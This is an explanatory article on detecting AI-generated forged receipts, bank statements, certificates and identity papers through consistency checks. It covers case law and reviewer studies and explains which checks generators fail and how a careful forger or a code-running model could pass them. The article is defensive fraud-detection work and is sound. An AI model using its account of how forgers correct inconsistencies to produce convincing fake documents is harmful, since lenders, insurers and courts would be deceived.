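# Consistency checks for exposing AI-generated fraudulent documents: how well they work and how long they last

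## What is a consistency check, and what can it show?

A consistency check tests whether the statements in a document agree with each other, with related documents or with outside records. Lenders, insurers, auditors, courts and journals run these checks on the paperwork they receive, by computer or by careful reading. Generative AI has made the checks more important because anyone can now produce a convincing payslip, medical certificate or legal brief in seconds, so looking right is poor evidence that a document is real. The content can still be tested for problems such as sums that don't add up or citations to sources that nobody can find.

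A case from Tasmania illustrates a consistency check. On 16 February 2026 Christopher Worker, who was on bail and expecting a prison term, failed to appear in the Hobart Magistrates Court. His lawyer handed over a handwritten certificate, dated the previous day and apparently from a doctor at the Royal Hobart Hospital, stating that Worker was undergoing major surgery. The court accepted it and adjourned. In *State of Tasmania v Christopher John Worker*, the sentencing judge, Cuthbertson (2026), recounted that police then obtained the hospital's records and found that Worker had not been a patient between 1 January and 20 February. The hospital had given him a genuine certificate the previous November, and the February one carried the same reference number. The doctor who had apparently signed the February certificate confirmed that he had not issued it. Worker's partner admitted producing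 it at Worker's request.

The page contradicted the hospital's files, and people discovered this only because someone asked for the files. The judge mentions no flaw on the page itself that the magistrate overlooked.

### Three kinds of check

A within-document check, such as adding up a receipt, needs only the document itself. Fannie Mae, a US company that buys home loans from lenders, lists many warning signs of this kind in *Mortgage Fraud Prevention*. They include a payslip on which the tax withheld doesn't match the official tables and an employer's tax number in the wrong format.

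A cross-document check compares documents submitted together. If the Social Security number on a loan application differs from the one on the applicant's tax form, at least one of them is wrong. Fannie Mae gives a subtler example, in which two cheques would each pass alone, but number 303 is dated October and number 299 is dated November.

An external check looks something up outside the documents, such as a company number in the public register or a case citation in a legal database. The citation lookup exposes a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, paper or other source that does not exist. The outside source need not be an official record. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), a guide from the accountants' institute of England and Wales, advises comparing receipts with the employee's diary. According to FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, a bank can run a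 reverse image search on the photograph in an identity document and may find the same face in an online gallery of AI-made portraits.

All three kinds of check can apply to a single field. A passport number may have the wrong format, differ from the number on the visa form, or already belong to another passport in a database. The kinds differ in how much information the checker needs. Software can do much of this work. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for scanned passports, licences and birth certificates. Its simplest rule is that the issue date must not be in the future. Another rule checks whether the issue date was an official working day in the issuing country. The most elaborate retrieves every stored document of the same type and tests whether document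 numbers correlate with issue dates.

### The logic of a tripwire

Most of these checks work best as tripwires. A tripwire is a cheap check whose failure triggers closer examination and whose success proves nothing.

A failed check is only a reason to look further, because genuine documents fail too, for example when a clerk mistypes a number or someone moves house. The working-day rule would have flagged the Hobart certificate, since 15 February 2026 was a Sunday, but hospitals also issue genuine certificates on Sundays. Schmidberger and colleagues note that a document that triggers a warning may still be genuine. Fannie Mae tells lenders that a red flag does not necessarily mean fraudulent intent, though several in one file may signal it, and FinCEN includes a similar caution with its own list.

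Auditing standards set out this logic in writing. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 240* (2025), from Australia's auditing standards board, is the Australian version of IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud, and covers financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to investigate further if they have reason to believe that a record may not be authentic. Its examples of such reasons include duplicated serial numbers, which is close to the fault in the Hobart certificate, and an electronic file last edited after the date it was supposedly final. Possible next steps include hiring an expert and confirming directly with the third party. The second of these is issuer confirmation, which means asking the body named as the document's source whether it issued the document with this content. Auditors must respond to warning signs they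 come across, but the standard does not require them to run procedures designed to find inauthentic documents.

HRKatha, a human resources news site, reported a simple example of this sequence. A manager in Singapore thought an employee's medical certificate looked suspicious and tried to scan its QR code, but the code did not work. A bad copy could have caused this, so the employer asked for the original. The employee supplied a second fake, which confirmed the fraud.

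Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence that a document is genuine than it seems. A receipt with correct arithmetic may still record a dinner that never took place. Passing rules out only one mistake, and it is stronger evidence when more forgers still make that mistake.

### False, AI-made and fraudulent

A consistency check gives direct evidence about whether a document's content is false, but only indirect evidence about whether AI produced it or whether someone intended to deceive. People often conflate these three questions when they discuss such documents.

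A document can contain false information without any AI or bad intent, as when a payroll clerk swaps two digits. In *Beyond the Guide* (2023), Fannie Mae asks reviewers to establish the cause of every irregularity, and its list of causes starts with human error and ends with fraud.

An AI-generated document can be accurate and honest. AI scribes, for example, are programs that listen to a medical consultation and write it up. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that 40% of respondents to a November 2025 survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners regularly used them. A rule that treated AI-written medical letters as suspect would therefore flag letters from many ordinary doctors.

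Someone can also deceive without using AI or writing anything false. Fannie Mae counts a material omission as mortgage fraud, so an applicant who deliberately leaves out a second loan commits fraud even if every line on the form is true. Only another document, such as a credit report, would reveal the loan.

The standard example of a false document that nobody planned to forge is a court filing by a lawyer who doesn't know that a case it cites is invented. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer whose 2023 filing cited several such cases, testified that he took ChatGPT for a kind of search engine and did not think it could fabricate cases, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. The judge objected largely to the lawyers' later decision to stand by the cases instead of admitting the error. A filing can therefore start as a mistake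 and become something worse without any change to its text. Courts don't always need to decide whether a falsehood was deliberate. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that New Mexico's highest court held a defence lawyer in contempt for failing to verify a brief that contained invented witnesses.

The letter in Gefen's story is a purer case. It came from a urologist who used an AI scribe, and it stated that the patient, Rebecca Green, was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never done. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but could not work out how the claim had got in. A within-document check would have found little sign of the error, because the claim fitted the rest of the letter, which gave the mushrooms as a possible explanation for earlier bleeding around her kidney.

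People used fraudulent documents before chatbots existed. Between 2016 and 2018, a Hong Kong driver claimed sick leave and injury compensation with 88 certificates from a registered practitioner of Chinese medicine. Investigators found that the practitioner was out of town on the dates of 11 of them, according to The Standard's *Driver jailed for nine months after cheating compensation with fake medical certificates*. Even now, AI may account for a minority of false paperwork. ICAEW, citing the Financial Times, reports that the expenses software company AppZen put AI-made receipts at about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025. That figure can include only detected fraud, so it presumably misses the best fakes.

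Looking up a court case can show that a quotation from it is false, but not who or what invented the quotation. *Judge slams Ontario lawyer for filing made-up legal quotes* (Humphreys, 2026) reports that a lawyer filed seven fake quotations from court cases and blamed human error, not AI. The judge was sceptical and wondered whether the explanation made things worse. To judge whether AI wrote a text, some people use a text detector, a program that estimates this from the wording alone. Evidence of intent has to come from people's conduct. *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (Law Society of Ireland) reports that, of two British solicitors whose filings contained false citations, one had reported himself to his regulator and the other blamed a part-time trainee.

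The word "genuine" is also confusing because it can mean either authentic or true. AUASB treats a record as authentic if the named source produced it, had the authority to do so, and nobody has improperly altered it since, but such a record can still be false. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* recounts that the British Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's claim in a letter that relied on a July 2021 policy note, which the judge concluded seems never to have existed. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the consultancy Deloitte gave a Canadian province a healthcare report that cited several non-existent studies and credited them to real researchers. Issuer confirmation would have cleared both documents because each came from the body named on it, whereas looking up the citations exposed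 the problems.

### How the forger works

An AI-generated document is one whose entire content comes from a generative model. OECD's *Austrian Man Sentenced for Using ChatGPT to Forge Medical Diploma* (2026) describes a 27-year-old engineer who sent a diploma of this kind to a regional medical association, hoping to be listed as a doctor. An AI-edited document is a genuine one in which an AI tool has changed some fields. The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts* describes a man in Busan who photographed his own hospital certificate and had ChatGPT extend the dates of his stay. He used this and similar forgeries to collect 150 million won from insurers in 11 payments over about a year. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of forged identity documents, also distinguishes edits to single fields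 from full synthesis.

A generated document offers more places to find a contradiction than an edited one, because every name, number and date in it may be invented. An edited document keeps the real hospital, doctor and reference number, so a check has to examine one of the few changed fields or something that depends on them. Editing doesn't require AI either. In *State of Tasmania v Matthew Allan Ward*, Estcourt (2024) sentenced a man who had altered the time of attendance on a certificate from the same Hobart hospital, a change that could be made with a pen.

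Forgers also differ in diligence. A careless forger submits whatever the tool produced, including wrong totals, while a prepared forger runs the known checks and corrects the document first. A forger's diligence has little to do with how good the fake looks. Das and colleagues describe an underground site that sold photorealistic passports and driving licences for about $15 each, so a careless buyer could submit a realistic passport with a birth date that doesn't match the rest of the file. AUASB warns auditors that procedures that are good at detecting error may be poor at detecting fraud. An honest mistake stays in a document until someone finds it, but a prepared forger looks for inconsistencies and corrects them before anyone else checks.

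### Cost and accuracy

A consistency check takes seconds of computing or minutes of a clerk's time. Confirming a document with its issuer requires a call or letter and then a wait, and a hospital will not discuss a patient with just any caller. A laboratory examination of the paper and ink costs more than either.

Some checks are quick only because of earlier work or spending. In the system that Schmidberger and colleagues describe, engineers write the rules by hand, which takes long enough that the researchers trained language models to do it. A lookup is quick only for people with access to the right database, and Schwartz told the court that his firm's legal research account had limited coverage of federal cases. Showing that something does not exist also takes longer than showing that it does. A real case usually turns up in one search, but a reader looking for an invented one has to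 try a second database and a third. The Law Society of Ireland reports a British tribunal judge's complaint that hunting for such authorities was wasting judges' time.

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a check performs. Recall is the share of false documents that the check flags. If 100 forged receipts come in and it flags 60, recall is 60%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine documents that it flags. The base rate is the share of all documents received that are false. It depends on the documents coming in rather than on the check, but it strongly affects how many of the flagged documents are forgeries.

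Of the three, recall is the hardest to measure from everyday work, because nobody can count the forgeries that went undetected. Researchers avoid this problem by planting their own fakes among genuine documents, so they know which documents are fake. An office that relies on its own files has no list of the fakes in them. If the police had not asked for the hospital's records, the court would still have Worker's certificate on file as genuine.

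## How do the checks work, and why do AI-made documents fail them?

Forensic document examiners, who study disputed papers for courts, were looking for contradictions long before AI. Their classic consistency check is to search for anachronisms, which are things in a document that did not exist on its stated date, such as a telephone mentioned in a letter dated 1850. The check works because a forger writes from a later time and easily forgets what did not exist yet.

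### Anachronism as evidence

The most famous case is the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the fourth-century Roman emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Popes cited it in disputes with secular rulers, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked it in 1440 in a treatise published in English as *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922). Valla had a motive, because he worked for a king in conflict with the pope, but his arguments didn't depend on it. The decree lists "satraps" among Constantine's nobles, although Roman officials had no such title in the fourth century. It ranks Constantinople among the leading bishoprics, but the city did not yet have that rank or that name. It also describes the emperor's diadem as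 gold, when a Roman diadem was a band of cloth.

Valla also ran an external check. Whoever governed Rome issued coins, so if popes had ruled there, papal coins should have survived. In Project Gutenberg's text of the treatise, Valla says that he owns many gold coins of Constantine and his successors, but that nobody had ever mentioned seeing one from a pope of that era.

In *The Donation of Constantine and the critique of Lorenzo Valla* (Pearse, 2001), the amateur historian Roger Pearse went through Valla's arguments one by one and found the core sound but several points weak. For instance, a copyist's error could explain the mention of satraps. Valla also argued that Constantine had made his gifts to an earlier pope, but he relied on a text that was itself forged, and a consistency check is only as reliable as the record it uses for comparison.

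Later historians used the same kind of evidence to work out when the forger lived. Christopher Coleman explains in the introduction to his translation of Valla's treatise that "satraps" and several other expressions are typical of papal documents from the mid-eighth century. They make the reign of Pope Paul I, from 757 to 767, the most likely date.

A modern version of the argument uses typefaces, and a Pakistani corruption case shows how it can go wrong. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of offshore company records, linked the children of Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to four luxury flats in London. His daughter, Maryam Nawaz, said she was only a trustee for her brother and produced a trust deed dated February 2006. According to the BBC's *Pakistani corruption case hinges on a font*, investigators replied that the deed was in Calibri, a Microsoft typeface that did not go on sale until 2007.

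A typeface can exist before it goes on sale, so its release date alone is not conclusive. Dawn's *Witness says Calibri font existed in beta version* reported that Robert Radley, the British examiner who had identified the typeface, conceded under cross-examination in 2018 that a test version of Windows had included Calibri since April 2005. In a written statement that Dawn obtained, Radley described three ways of getting the typeface before its launch and accepted that tens of thousands of people had used it. He still considered the deed a fabrication, because installing such software took unusual technical knowledge.

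Calibri's designer, Lucas de Groot, proposed a better test in Dawn's *We asked the creator of Calibri font to weigh in*. Anyone keen enough on the typeface to use it in 2006 should be able to show other Calibri documents from that year, held by other people.

The courts disagreed about how much the typeface proved. The trial court accepted Radley's opinion, held that the deed was made after the date on it and sentenced Maryam Nawaz to seven years in prison, according to The News' *Nawaz, Maryam convicted*. The Islamabad High Court overturned the conviction in 2022, largely because prosecutors had not proved the underlying corruption. Dawn's *IHC says trial court order against Sharif family was ‘incorrect’* (2022) reports that the appeal judges also noted Radley's concession about the typeface. The High Court's order, as quoted in Minute Mirror's *Avenfield reference IHC says NAB failed to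 prove case*, calls Calibri the only evidence that the deeds were bogus and adds that "even that evidence was not credible".

An anachronism proves a document false only if nobody could have used the word, object or typeface before a firmly established date. If that date is less certain, the anachronism shows only that the document is unusual.

Software can apply the same logic. Schmidberger and colleagues illustrate their document-checking system with a made-up rule that a German driving licence issued between March 2000 and March 2010 must be plastic. A generator can easily break rules like this because its training material mixes documents from many years. For example, if someone asks for a phone bill from 2012, the generator may draw the company's current logo.

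### What examiners lose without the paper

In the Calibri case, Radley used a video spectral comparator to lay one scanned document over another and see whether they were identical. The machine can also tell inks apart by how they respond to infrared light, but this doesn't work on scans because they contain no ink.

An original gives an examiner much more evidence. Forensic Science Simplified's *Principles of Forensic Document Examination*, an introductory guide, lists ink, paper, writing tools, stamps and seals among sources of clues. According to the guide's *How It's Done*, crime laboratory equipment includes ultraviolet lamps and electrostatic devices that reveal dents left by writing on another sheet.

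Das and colleagues compare how much of this evidence survives different ways of capturing an identity document. A person holding the card can feel its raised elements and look for inks that react to ultraviolet light. A good flatbed scan loses both but preserves microprinting, which is text too small to read without magnification. A phone photo adds blur, distortion and compression, but it also contains traces of the camera's sensor and sometimes a wavy interference pattern that shows the photo was taken of a screen. Every further copy loses a little more, and Forensic Science Simplified warns that an examiner who receives a copy of a copy may be unable to reach any conclusion.

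A document's content survives copying much better than the physical evidence in its paper and ink. A wrong total on the original is still wrong on the tenth photocopy, as long as it is legible. This makes consistency checks especially useful for documents that arrive as files, such as an AI-generated receipt, which has no paper original to examine unless the forger prints one.

### Arithmetic

The simplest rule is that the items on a receipt must add up to the subtotal. Suppose a café receipt lists items at $7.40, $12.95 and $4.20, with a subtotal of $25.45. The items add up to $24.55, so the receipt fails the check.

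A checker can also test the sales tax. If the items add up to $24.55 and the tax rate is 8.25%, the tax should be $2.03 and the total $26.58. If the receipt instead shows tax of $2.10 and a total of $27.55, those figures agree with the printed subtotal of $25.45, and the mistake is more likely to be in one of the item prices. The checker has to allow for untaxed items, discounts and tips, and for tills that round the tax on each item separately, which can change the result by a cent or two.

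How much an error suggests fraud also depends on how the document was produced. The false subtotal is the true one with two digits swapped, a common slip when people copy figures by hand, so on a handwritten bill it would be weak evidence of fraud. But a till calculates its totals, which makes the same error on a printed receipt much harder to explain as an honest mistake.

AI-generated receipts contain arithmetic errors because image models draw digits as shapes and do not calculate them. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made 935 fake receipts with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o wrote the text of each receipt, with eight to ten items, a subtotal and tax at 8.25%, and GPT-Image-1 turned the text into a realistic photograph. Most of the receipts contained basic arithmetic errors. In the researchers' example, the prices add up to $24.74 but the printed subtotal is $24.99, which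 looks normal to anyone who doesn't add up the prices.

Image models get sums wrong partly because training rewards them for producing pictures that resemble real ones. A receipt that shows $24.99 instead of $24.74 differs from a correct one by only a few pixels, so training would penalize a smudged logo more. Zhang and colleagues blame the drawing stage for the wrong sums, but some may have arisen earlier, since language models also miscalculate. The researchers saved the text of each receipt alongside its picture, so it is possible to trace where a particular error began.

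A bank statement is a stricter test than a receipt because every line depends on the previous one. The rule is:

new balance = previous balance + amount of the transaction

Payments out count as negative amounts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes an invented bank statement that opens at 2,450,000 rupees. A supplier payment of 125,000 reduces the balance to 2,325,000, and a customer's payment of 286,500 raises it to 2,611,500. Bank charges of 1,250 reduce it to 2,610,250, and a payroll of 480,000 leaves 2,130,250.

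Suppose a forger cuts the payroll to 180,000. The balance on that line should become 2,430,250, so the old balance exposes the change. If the forger corrects that balance, the next line no longer adds up. Correcting every balance on the statement moves the contradiction to the opening balance of the following month. A statement with 60 transactions contains 60 of these equations, and an image model that draws plausible amounts will almost certainly break some of them.

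Innocent documents can fail arithmetic checks too. One of Lonkar's examples is an invoice whose lines add up correctly, but its tax is 10,772.50 rupees on a subtotal of 60,750, which is 17.7% rather than India's standard 18%. A tax check would flag the invoice, even though Lonkar invented it as an illustration and had no reason to deceive anyone.

The software that reads the page can also cause a false alarm. Accountants often put outgoing payments in brackets, and Lonkar points out that a program that reads "(480,000.00)" as a positive amount can make the running balance of a correct statement look wrong. It is more dangerous for a program to correct an unlikely-looking figure without flagging the change, because that could erase the evidence of a forgery. Lonkar recommends storing the exact characters on the page separately from any interpretation of them.

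### Dates

The weekday in a date has to match the calendar. "Monday 14 March 2026" is impossible because that day was a Saturday. Anyone can check this by counting from a date whose weekday they know. For example, the forged Hobart certificate was dated 15 February 2026, a Sunday, and 14 March came 27 days later, which is three weeks and six days, so it fell on a Saturday.

This check is weaker than adding up a receipt, because a random weekday is right one time in seven, while a made-up subtotal has to be correct to the cent to pass.

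Dates also have to fit each other. A patient can't leave hospital before arriving, and an invoice dated 18 October that allows 30 days for payment falls due on 17 November.

A date can pass all these tests and still fall on a day when the issuer was closed. For example, 3 October 2025 was a Friday, but it was also German Unity Day, a national holiday on which passport offices close. The working-day rule that Schmidberger and colleagues mention would flag a German passport with that issue date. The rule needs an accurate calendar for each place, since some German holidays apply only in certain states, and it doesn't suit an online shop that sends invoices every day of the year.

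Language models, the programs behind chatbots, get dates wrong because they write a document piece by piece, each time choosing what could plausibly come next without looking anything up. Date formats appear millions of times in training text, so a model reproduces them correctly. The fact that 14 March 2026 was a Saturday appears far less often, and not at all if the model's training ended before anyone wrote about that day. Unless the model works out the weekday, it is about as likely to write "Monday" as "Saturday".

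### Check digits

Many account and identity numbers include one or two digits that the issuer calculates from all the others, so that a computer can reject the number if a clerk mistypes it. Payment cards and Canadian social insurance numbers use a method called the Luhn test.

The check on the invented number 40735128 starts from the right and doubles every second digit, subtracting 9 from any result above 9. The digits 2, 5, 7 and 4 become 4, 1, 5 and 8, which sum to 18. The remaining digits, 8, 1, 3 and 0, sum to 12. The total is 30, so the number passes because 30 is a multiple of 10. Changing the 5 to a 6 raises the total to 32, and the number fails. Changing any other single digit would also make it fail.

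A random number passes one time in ten, because exactly one of the ten possible final digits brings the total to a multiple of 10, whatever the other digits are.

International bank account numbers, or IBANs, use a stricter method called mod-97. A computer moves the first four characters to the end, converts the letters to numbers and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. A random number is about equally likely to leave any of the 97 possible remainders, so it passes about one time in 97. If a file contains three invoices with unrelated invented IBANs, all three would pass about once in 900,000 attempts.

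Language models fail these tests for the same reason that they get weekdays wrong. A model that has seen many German IBANs will start with "DE" and write the right number of digits, but the check digits depend on a calculation that the surrounding text does not contain. A model may also repeat a specimen number from a bank's instructions. These numbers usually pass the test, but a web search can reveal their source.

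Check digits are less useful on many everyday documents. Shops normally print only the last few digits of a card number on a receipt, which is too few for the Luhn test, and US Social Security numbers have no check digit. If a forger changes only the salary on a real payslip, the account number still passes the check.

### Sequence, and rules written by language models

When an issuer numbers its documents in order, a later document should have a higher number, a pattern that outsiders rarely see. Schmidberger and colleagues describe a German system that uses document data from the forensics department of the state criminal police in Baden-Württemberg. For each document type, the system can fit a straight line to the numbers and issue dates of all the examples in its database.

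Suppose an office issues about 200 certificates a week and reached number 41,000 on 5 January 2026. Ten weeks later, on 16 March, the number should be near 43,000. A certificate with that date and the number 58,300 deserves a closer look, even if everything on the page is plausible. A simpler rule in the same system checks that no two documents share a number. A database of hospital certificates with that rule would have flagged the Hobart certificate, which reused an old reference number.

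Generators fail sequence checks because the numbering pattern exists only in the issuer's or the checker's files. But the checks need many genuine documents for comparison, and they don't work for issuers that assign numbers at random.

Schmidberger and colleagues tested how well language models could write such rules. A model had to turn a rule in ordinary language, such as the one about plastic driving licences, into working code. Because privacy requirements kept the data on local machines, the researchers chose two small open models that could run on a single graphics card, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenCoder 8B. They trained the models on the system's 110,000 lines of code, then added 35 rules written by human experts, 100 similar rules written by a larger model, and a large set of facts about real documents.

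The researchers altered recorded document properties, such as a passport's cover material, and asked the models for 20 rules to detect the changes. Each model tried each rule five times, and an attempt succeeded only if the code's output exactly matched that of a reference version. Before extra training, neither model succeeded on any attempt. Afterwards, the best results were 26% on the easier rules, from Llama, and 30% on the harder ones, from OpenCoder.

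One frequent fault was in the opening lines, which decide whether a rule applies to a document. When the researchers stopped this fault from halting the program, the best results rose to 44% and 50%. Repeated attempts also helped. Llama got nine of the ten easier rules right at least once in five tries, and OpenCoder got seven of the ten harder ones.

These figures measure how well the models write code, not how many forgeries the rules would catch in practice. Both models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards, so a newer one would probably do much better. An advantage of this approach over asking a model whether a document looks forged is that an expert can read and correct a rule before anyone relies on it, which is essential if most first attempts are wrong.

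### Names and identifiers

A person, company or payment should have the same details wherever it appears. Lonkar's invented papers include an invoice to Meridian Retail Services and a remittance advice, a note to a supplier showing what a payment covers. Both show invoice number NS-INV-20481 and the amount 71,522.50 rupees.

The checker has to compare the right figures. Another invoice on the same remittance advice comes to 24,780 rupees before a 500-rupee deduction and 24,280 after it. The original invoice should match the higher figure, so comparing it with the lower one would raise a false alarm.

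An identifier can also contradict other details on the same page. Meridian's tax number begins with 27, the code for the Indian state of Maharashtra, and its address is in Pune, in the same state. If the number began with 07, the code for Delhi, the mismatch would need an explanation.

Fully generated documents often contradict each other because a forger requests them separately. If someone asks for a payslip in one conversation and a tax form in another, the model may have no record of the employer's number it invented for the payslip. It then generates a different plausible number for the tax form, and the mismatch is visible only when someone compares the two documents.

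AI-edited documents fail differently, because an image tool asked to change one field redraws that part of the picture and does not track the other places where the same information appears. For example, a March payslip might show pay of 3,000 for the month and 9,000 for the year so far. If a forger raises the monthly figure to 4,000, the yearly figure should become 10,000, and the tax and take-home pay should change too. The employee's bank statement will also still show the old salary. The man in Busan who had ChatGPT extend his hospital stay faced a similar problem, because a longer stay normally means more nights on the bill.

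Identity cards in two scripts are even harder to edit. Das and colleagues found that AI tools repeatedly produce faulty lettering when they alter text in non-Latin scripts. A forger who changes the name on an Indian card could therefore produce a convincing version in English and a garbled one in Hindi.

### What changes when a model can run code or search

Many current AI systems can write and run small programs while they answer. A program can reliably add up prices, find a weekday, carry a balance down a page or test a check digit, which removes the main cause of errors in all four tasks. But the model has to use the tool. If it writes down a plausible total without calculating it, the risk of error is the same as before. An image model can also misdraw a correct figure, so the picture may contain a wrong sum even when the text behind it was right.

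A model with search can look up public facts, such as a company's registered address, the tax rate on a given date or the year a typeface went on sale. It can also check whether a court case or scientific paper exists before citing it.

Neither tool gives a model access to the private records that show which reference numbers a hospital used last week or whether a particular man was in surgery there, so checks against the hospital's own files are still useful.

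A model can fix only some editing errors. If it rereads the whole payslip after changing the salary, it can also update the tax and the yearly total, but it can't change the bank statement that a lender gets directly from the bank or the earlier payslip the lender already has on file.

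## How many AI-made receipts, statements and identity papers are caught?

In published tests, reviewers caught anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all of the AI-made financial documents. The tests differ in how flawed the forgeries were and in what the researchers asked the reviewers to do. For example, a wrong total exposes a forged receipt only if someone adds up the prices.

The two most useful tests come from researchers at Scam AI, which sells software for detecting deepfakes and forged documents. One test used receipts generated from scratch, and the other used real bank, payroll and tax documents on which an AI tool had replaced the owner's identity. Scam AI benefits if lenders and insurers conclude that their staff can't spot forgeries, so independent tests deserve extra weight. But it has published the receipts, so other researchers can recheck those results.

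### Receipts made from scratch

Zhang and colleagues mixed their 935 generated receipts with 300 photographs of real ones. In February 2026 they showed every image to five AI models that can read pictures. They asked each model to rate how realistic the receipt looked, check the sums, tax and rounding, judge whether the address, items and dates were plausible, and decide whether AI had generated the receipt. Thirty people also rated the images for realism on a scale from 1 to 5.

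The last column of the table shows how often each model reported that the prices on a generated receipt did not add up to the subtotal.

| Reviewer | Recall | False positive rate | Wrong sums reported on generated receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
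| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| 30 people | 77.0% | 12.0% | not asked |

Claude did best overall, missing 26 of the 935 generated receipts and wrongly flagging 21 of the 300 real ones. Gemini missed about 180 but wrongly flagged only seven, which might suit a company that worries more about false accusations than missed fakes. Grok caught the largest share of generated receipts but is useless as a detector, because it also flagged 271 of the 300 real ones. Llama accepted almost every receipt, real or generated. Stronger models have come out since, so the ranking matters less than how widely the results vary.

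The figures for people are harder to interpret because the researchers asked only how realistic each receipt looked, not whether it was fake, and counted a realism score of 3 or below as a detection. A cut-off of 2 would lower recall to 48.5% and the false positive rate to 6.0%, while a cut-off of 4 would raise them to 93.1% and 30.7%. The median rating took 14 seconds, which is hardly enough time to add up ten prices by hand.

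People were better than the models at telling real receipts from generated ones by appearance. They gave real receipts an average score of 4.47 and generated ones 2.60, a wider gap than any model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude and Gemini still did better overall because they checked the sums. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because no group of people was asked to check the sums.

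### How many of the sums were really wrong?

The figures of 97.2% from Claude and 85.9% from Gemini are the models' own judgements. All five models were given the same receipts, so there is only one correct figure, yet their answers range from 10.4% to 97.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe the assessments as confirmed in one passage, but they list the lack of independent verification of the arithmetic as a limitation.

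The paper also doesn't report how often the models found wrong sums on the real receipts. A model that misreads faded digits would find errors on real receipts too, which may be why Grok called nine in ten of them fake.

For every model, the share of generated receipts it flagged for a wrong sum is within about ten percentage points of the share it labeled fake. The researchers say the wrong sums led to the fake labels. But each model gave all its answers in a single response, so labeling a receipt fake may instead have led the model to report a wrong sum. A simple program that added up the printed prices would show whether the sums were really wrong.

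Most of the sums on the generated receipts were probably wrong, though the exact share is unknown. Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, both reported errors on more than 85% of these receipts. Gemini also accepted nearly all the real receipts, so it wasn't simply flagging every receipt.

The two groups of receipts also differed in ways unrelated to arithmetic. The real ones were JPEG files from public image collections and covered a wide range of countries. The generated ones were PNG files that mostly imitated North American shops, and some had placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA". A model could have used some of these differences to tell the groups apart without checking any sums.

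Researchers can remove some of these differences. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, saved all their generated images as JPEGs before testing detectors on them, so that the detectors could not use file format to identify fakes. Zhang and colleagues had no such control, and they also reported the sources of their real receipts carelessly. The text lists ExpressExpense and Roboflow, but a label in one figure lists two other collections. That figure also still contains a note to replace its samples with actual images.

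### A simulated forger who gets the sums right

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how well the models would do against a forger who had corrected the arithmetic. They reused the models' existing answers rather than making better forgeries, and kept a detection only if the model had also given the receipt a realism score of 1 or 2, or had found a fault in its address, items or dates. They counted detections based on arithmetic alone as misses.

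They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged documents that are really false:

F1 = 2 × fakes caught ÷ (2 × fakes caught + false alarms + fakes missed)

Without the arithmetic, Claude's score fell from 0.975 to 0.918, Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840 and Grok's from 0.873 to 0.861. The researchers called these three models surprisingly resilient. GPT-5 Nano's score fell further, from 0.685 to 0.518.

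F1 is misleading here because three-quarters of the images are fakes. A reviewer who called every receipt fake would catch all 935, raise 300 false alarms and score 0.862, so Grok's 0.861 is not evidence of resilience. Gemini scores even lower, at 0.840, although it is far more useful than such a reviewer.

Recall is easier to interpret, and it can be calculated from the scores using the formula. Claude's recall falls from 97% to between 85% and 87%, Gemini's from 81% to about 73%, and GPT-5 Nano's from 53% to about 35%.

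Even these figures are probably too high for a real forger who corrects the sums. The models had seen the wrong sums when they rated realism and plausibility, which may have lowered those ratings too. The simulation also leaves the forger's other mistakes uncorrected, including the placeholder addresses. Gemini gave every generated receipt a realism score above 2, so all its remaining detections relied on a fault in the address, items or dates. If the forger fixed those as well, Gemini's recall would fall to zero and Claude's to 52% at most under the simulation's rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a forger would be much harder to catch.

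### Edited loan documents

Reviewers did much worse on documents that were mostly genuine. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 of the first author's real documents, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI coding agents replaced the owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, producing 134 forged PDFs in three packages. The agents left every amount, date and balance unchanged, so adding up the figures would not have exposed the edits.

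The edits created other contradictions. On some statements, the account number in the summary ended in different digits from the one in the detailed section. Some tax forms gave different taxpayer numbers for the same applicant. The researchers deliberately left these mismatches in, so the study measures what reviewers notice in a flawed forgery.

The researchers hired three freelancers with experience as underwriters or loan processors and gave each of them one package. They asked for an ordinary review, including any concerns about authenticity. The reviewers knew they were taking part in research, but not that the files were forged. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear", 15 were "suspicious" and two were "insufficient information".

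The researchers then compared the reviewers' reasons with the original documents. In 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%), at least one reason pointed to something the edit had changed. All 14 involved mismatched identifiers. Reviewers cited an account number that differed within one file in nine judgements, taxpayer numbers that differed between forms in three, and a balance letter whose account number no longer matched the applicant's brokerage statement in two.

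| What the file contradicted | Files reviewed | Files with a concern that an edit supported |
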